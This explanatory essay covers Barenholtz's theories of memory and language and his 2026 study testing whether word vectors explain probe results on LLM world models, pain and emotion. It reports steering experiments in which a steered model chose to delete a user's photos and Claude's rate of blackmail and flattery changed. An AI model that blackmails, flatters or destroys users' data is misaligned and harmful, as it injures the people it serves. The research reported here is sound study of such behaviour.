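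*Memory Isn't Real*, an unsigned essay that makes the same argument, adds that people can imagine their mother doing a cartwheel into a ball pit, and treats this as a sign that they never retrieved anything. But someone can edit a photograph to make a new picture and still have the original. Maria's image looks like her mother, so her brain must have kept information about that face. Keeping it in the strengths of connections is still storing it. Psychologists already accept that people partly rebuild their memories, and the essay cites their research. The new claim is that retrieval never happens, and these examples don't establish it.

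Barenholtz thinks the brain generates the next useful output, whether an image, a word or a movement, and doesn't have to guess at anything outside. This can sound like predictive processing, an influential theory in neuroscience that the brain uses a model of the world to predict what the senses will receive next, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. That theory could explain Maria's image as the output of this model running without input. But Barenholtz objects to the word "predict" because it implies "some external thing that you're trying to model".

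Barenholtz hasn't consistently distinguished his theory from predictive processing. He told a newsletter reader that people probably learn language by predicting the next word and getting feedback when they are right or wrong. In predictive processing, people learn in much the same way. The remaining disagreement is whether the predictions come from a model of the world or only from patterns in earlier sequences.

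He extends the idea to working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds. In the transcribed talk, he says that people don't look up what they said earlier in a sentence, because the earlier words are still influencing the next ones. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026), he measured how this kind of influence fades in texts and transcribed speech. He gave a language model more and more of the preceding words and recorded how much better it predicted a passage. Then he repeated this with the preceding words scrambled and subtracted that improvement from the first, which isolated the benefit of word order.

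In ten collections from six language families, the benefit per token fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the distance in tokens. A word 100 tokens back therefore has about a tenth of the influence of a word 10 tokens back. But there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 back as between 10 and 100, so the two stretches matter about equally in total:

∫₁₀¹⁰⁰ (1/d) dd = ∫₁₀₀¹⁰⁰⁰ (1/d) dd = ln 10

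The pattern disappeared in artificial sequences without any order, and DNA and protein sequences didn't show it clearly. Barenholtz argues that a smooth decline is hard to reconcile with a sharp division between what people hold in mind and what they retrieve. The data may not support that argument, because writers can reread their drafts and work from outlines, so the order in a finished text needn't mirror the writer's memory. Barenholtz calls the connection to how people produce and understand language an open question.

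### His views on AI

Barenholtz calls LLMs intelligent but doubts that they feel anything. In a note published on April 22, 2026, which the philosopher Matthew Segall summarizes in footnotes2plato's *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*, Barenholtz argues that the only experiences we know to exist are sensory ones, and that LLMs have no body, no point of view in space and nothing around them that is good or bad for them. Segall agrees that LLMs aren't conscious but thinks people also experience thought itself, which sensations can't fully explain. Barenholtz is less clear about whether LLMs understand language. He told Levin that image generators seemed to understand it, yet in his theory the words inside a model are empty symbols.

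In June 2025 Barenholtz responded to Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. According to its abstract, quoted in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (Willison, 2025), the reasoning models of the time failed completely on puzzles above a certain complexity, and their reasoning effort fell as puzzles approached that level. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, or 1,023 with ten. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, took this as further proof that such models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably", that is, on problems unlike their training data.

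In *LLMs are Doing What We Do. Maybe That's A Problem. Maybe not*, Barenholtz suggested that the models had learned from people to give up, since people also skip steps and stop early when they reason in words. He thought models with more memory might do better, unless human text held them back. After a reader's comment, he added a postscript saying that people solve such puzzles with mental images or pen and paper, so the failure was a limit of language and not of language models. The two answers don't fit together well, because if people don't solve these puzzles in words, a model can learn little from text about where they give up. By August 2026 Sripada was describing models that divide a hard task into parts and hand them to other agents, so learning from human text evidently hadn't kept models at their 2025 limits.

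Barenholtz told Levin he expected that artificial agents left to communicate with each other would never invent anything like human language, because it is too good. He acknowledged that he might be wrong.

He and Hahn have also argued, in Theories of Everything's *The (Terrifying) Theory That Your Thoughts Were Never Your Own*, that language writes its own software into people's minds and shapes what they do. Their claim is about language in general, and Barenholtz has taken no clear public position on whether chatbot text will change how people think, whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or how governments should regulate it.

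## What did his 2026 study of language models test and find?

Researchers can read a city's location, or the year a person died, from the internal numbers of an LLM. Barenholtz tested whether word associations alone could explain this. He found that simple word vectors, which involve no language model, hold much of the same information, although the LLMs still did better. He concludes that reading out a location doesn't prove that an LLM has a map of the world, but he doesn't claim that LLMs lack one.

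### Reading a map out of a model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2, a family of LLMs from Meta. They gave the model the names of 39,585 places, one at a time, and recorded its hidden state at the last token of each name. In Llama-2-7B, the smallest version, a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a probe, a simple predictor that reads a property from such numbers. Theirs was a weighted sum:

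latitude ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

The x's are the model's numbers for one place, and the weights (w) and the constant (b) are the same for every place. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights that best fit most of the places, then used them to predict where the others were. They did the same for longitude and for the year of death of 37,539 historical figures.

They scored the predictions with R², which compares a probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

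R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average, and below 0 if they are worse. Depending on the size of the model, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that LLMs have "basic ingredients of a world model", though they noted that a probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information the probe extracts.

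Gary Marcus answered in *muddles about models* that some statistics of text will track such facts anyway, and that the result gave him no reason to think LLMs have explicit models of the world. A 2021 study had already found that GPT-2 and similar models located cities no better than word vectors did. Gurnee and Tegmark considered that study too small, since it used a few hundred cities and small models, but they didn't try word vectors on their own data.

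### The same test with word vectors

Barenholtz (2026) ran that comparison in *World Properties without World Models*, which he first posted in March. The current version drops an earlier analysis of 272 cities and uses Gurnee and Tegmark's full lists of places and people.

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words it occurs with. Names of places in the same region tend to occur with words for the same languages, institutions and weather, so their lists are similar. A word's list doesn't change with the sentence, so "sharp" has the same numbers in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

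Barenholtz used three published sets of embeddings, with 300 numbers per word. He represented each name by the average of its words' embeddings and trained the same kind of probe on these averages. On about 7,000 places and 7,000 people not used in training, the probes reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death.

He also looked for the words most similar to the names of places in each direction. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to the names of American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can combine many such hints to find roughly the right part of the world, even though none of these words refers to a longitude.

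Averaging word vectors loses a lot of information. "Long Beach" becomes the average of "long" and "beach", which has little to do with the city in California. So Barenholtz also used entity vectors, which give each Wikipedia article its own list of numbers, computed from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares these vectors with two LLMs, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Pythia-2.8B, on the places and people that have an entity vector.

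| | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, year of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged words (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

On year of death, the entity vectors nearly match Llama-2. Barenholtz describes them as matching Pythia on places, and their R² does, but their typical error is twice as large as Pythia's. R² squares the errors, so a few very large misses affect it heavily. Pythia is usually much closer to the right place, so for the R² values to match, it must sometimes miss by more than the entity vectors do.

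The entity vectors also have two advantages over the LLM. Each vector already belongs to the right place or person, while an LLM has to work out which one a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which was the source of the datasets. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison is uneven for both reasons. He uses it to show that once the right place or person is known, fixed word associations are enough for most of the probe's success.

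### Knowing the country

A probe can also have a high R² while getting little right. Suppose one country has three places at latitudes 43, 46 and 49, and another has three at −20, −33 and −46. A predictor given only the country predicts 46 for the first three and −33 for the other three. Its squared errors total 9 + 0 + 9 + 169 + 0 + 169 = 356. The average of all six latitudes is 6.5, and the squared distances from that average total 9,717.5, so the predictor's R² is 1 − 356/9,717.5, or about 0.96.

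R² = 1 − 356 / 9,717.5 ≈ 0.96

The predictor scores 0.96 without any idea which place in either country is farther north.

The same is true of the real data. Guessing that each place is at the average position for its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark had foreseen that if a model recorded only which country each place was in, the probe could learn where the countries are from its training examples, and the map would be in the probe rather than in the model. They tested this by leaving out one country at a time. The predictions got worse but stayed well above chance, which they called weak evidence for a map, since the model might still be recording larger regions.

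Barenholtz measured how well each probe orders places within a country, using a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia, and 0.06 and 0.05 for averaged GloVe vectors. He concludes that the LLMs' advantage lies mostly in getting the country right, and that richer word associations could do this too.

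His own further analysis suggests that Llama-2 contains more detail than this. Training a probe reduces its total error, and nearly all of that error comes from differences between countries, so the probe may pick up little finer detail. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's numbers that country membership could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what the word vectors could predict, they fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. He therefore could not trace most of this finer order to word vectors, at least with his linear method.

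Gurnee and Tegmark had also trained probes on places in the United States alone, where Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.80. Knowing which state a place is in could explain much of that score, just as knowing the country does for places worldwide, but Barenholtz didn't test word vectors on the US places.

Barenholtz also trained probes with whole continents left out, and every one did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. If the models held a map with straight axes for latitude and longitude, a probe trained on four continents should have located places on the fifth. A model whose map had some other layout could still fail this test. With whole periods of history left out, the two LLMs did slightly better than guessing the average (0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia), while all the static vectors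 he tested did worse. That small advantage is harder to explain as sorting people into familiar centuries, because the probes were not trained on the centuries they were tested on.

The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, which is small and old by 2026 standards. In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, moving from the 7B to the 70B version raised the score for places worldwide only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91, but raised the score for places in New York City from 0.22 to 0.36. If larger models improve mostly in fine detail, his results may be weak evidence about current models.

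### Pain

Barenholtz then applied the same control to claims about inner states. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 LLMs. They wrote 200 short descriptions, each ending in "I feel:". Half were about pain, including grief and humiliation, and the rest were about things like fear, harmless sensations or a train arriving. They subtracted the average hidden state for the second group from the average for the first to get a direction, then measured how far along it each sentence lay.

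They scored the result with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control sentence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On sentences they had held back, the LLMs scored 0.91–1.00 and averaged word vectors scored 0.85–0.88. The word vectors were much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences (0.66–0.71), which the LLMs separated in every case.

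Tagliabue and his co-authors replied in a revised version of their paper on October 31, 2026, thanking Barenholtz for inspiring a new set of tests. They built the pain direction from four sets of static embeddings and got almost the same AUC as he had. But the word vectors didn't reproduce other properties of an LLM's direction. LLMs scored about one standard deviation higher on the direction when a user insulted or manipulated the model than when the user was suffering. For word vectors this gap ranged from −0.44 to +0.30, because both kinds of conversation use similar words.

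Tagliabue and colleagues also changed who the insults were aimed at, for example from "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The pain score then rose only about half as far above its level in neutral conversations. This is good evidence that the direction reflects more than the average of the words. It doesn't rule out word statistics altogether, since averaging discards word order, and an LLM could learn from text alone that people respond differently when they themselves are insulted.

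They also tested behavior, which a word vector doesn't have. They steered models by adding the pain direction to the models' internal numbers during processing, then asked the models to choose between two buttons. One button deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other did nothing. With the pain direction added, a version of Qwen 2.5 32B fine-tuned for the experiment chose to delete the photos 75% of the time. It did so 13% of the time with a random direction of the same strength, and never without steering.

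The direction can change what a model does, but it's unclear whether it works like pain. When a button offered relief from pain with no downside, the steered model pressed it less often than the unsteered one (56% against 86%). The steered model also often named the harmful button both when asked which of two buttons was better and when asked which was worse. Without steering, in 560 trials where users actually insulted the model, it never chose to delete the photos.

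### Emotion

Anthropic researchers published the other study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, in 2026. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and found directions in its hidden states that matched the emotions. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or its synonyms, so that the directions would reflect the idea and not the word.

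Barenholtz doubted that this was enough. A story about a desperate man may mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left, and such words often appear near "desperate". Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so he used 709 that another model had written to the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. On topics held back from training, averaged word vectors identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Even directions made only from the vectors of the emotion words were right 28–33% of the time.

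The ban on emotion words therefore doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. But Claude never took this version of the test, so nobody knows how much better it would do.

As with pain, steering provides evidence that word vectors can't. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), steering Claude along these directions changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved, including through blackmail and flattery. Anthropic's researchers say Claude has "functional emotions", which doesn't mean that it feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) thinks even this claim is only partly right, because the directions influence what Claude writes but don't reorganize its attention, motivation and speed of decision the way emotions do in animals.

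### Could word associations form a map?

Barenholtz treats word associations as an alternative to a map, but a model could also build a map out of them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, published in February, explain how. They start from the observation that how often two places or times appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are:

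P(A and B together) = P(A) × P(B) × C(distance between A and B)

Here C is larger for things that are close together. They proved that if this holds for the months, word vectors will arrange the months in a circle, with each month 30 degrees from the next. They found this circle in word vectors and in LLMs. The circle remained even when they removed all the data on months appearing together, because words like "ski" also appear with some months more than others. They derived similar results for years, and for maps, which come out as curved sheets. If LLMs store a curved map, that might partly explain why Barenholtz's straight-line probes failed on continents left out of their training data.

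This supports his view that the structure comes from how people use words. But Karkada and colleagues also cite evidence that models use such structure in their calculations. On a circle of months, for example, adding five months to November means turning 150 degrees to reach April. If a model works out dates this way, it is using the circle as a calendar, regardless of where the circle came from.

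The dispute over world models is partly about what a model can do with its structure. Quanta Magazine describes an LLM that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed. A consistent street map would have let it find detours, so the model had evidently learned a patchwork of routes instead, which a probe alone would not necessarily have revealed.

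### Caution in the paper, confidence in the essays

Barenholtz does not claim that LLMs "necessarily lack internal models of the world", or that they lack inner states. He asks researchers who report a successful probe to run word vectors on the same items, and to check whether the LLM's advantage over them is just finer sorting or something of a different kind. As one test, he suggests using places whose real locations differ from what their names and associations would imply.

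Barenholtz makes stronger claims in his essays. A month before he posted the paper, he called the internal map an illusion in *The End of the World (Models)*. According to the introduction to his essay *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, from around the start of December, an LLM stores "no model of the world". The wording may be the magazine's, but his experiments don't support the claim.

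The December essay is mainly about people, and its argument doesn't depend on probes. Barenholtz asks why the brain wouldn't use information from the senses to act directly, without building a model first, if that information is enough to reconstruct the world. This argument works best for things a person can see, such as a door they are about to walk through, and less well for a driver at a closed road who has to choose a detour through streets they can't see.
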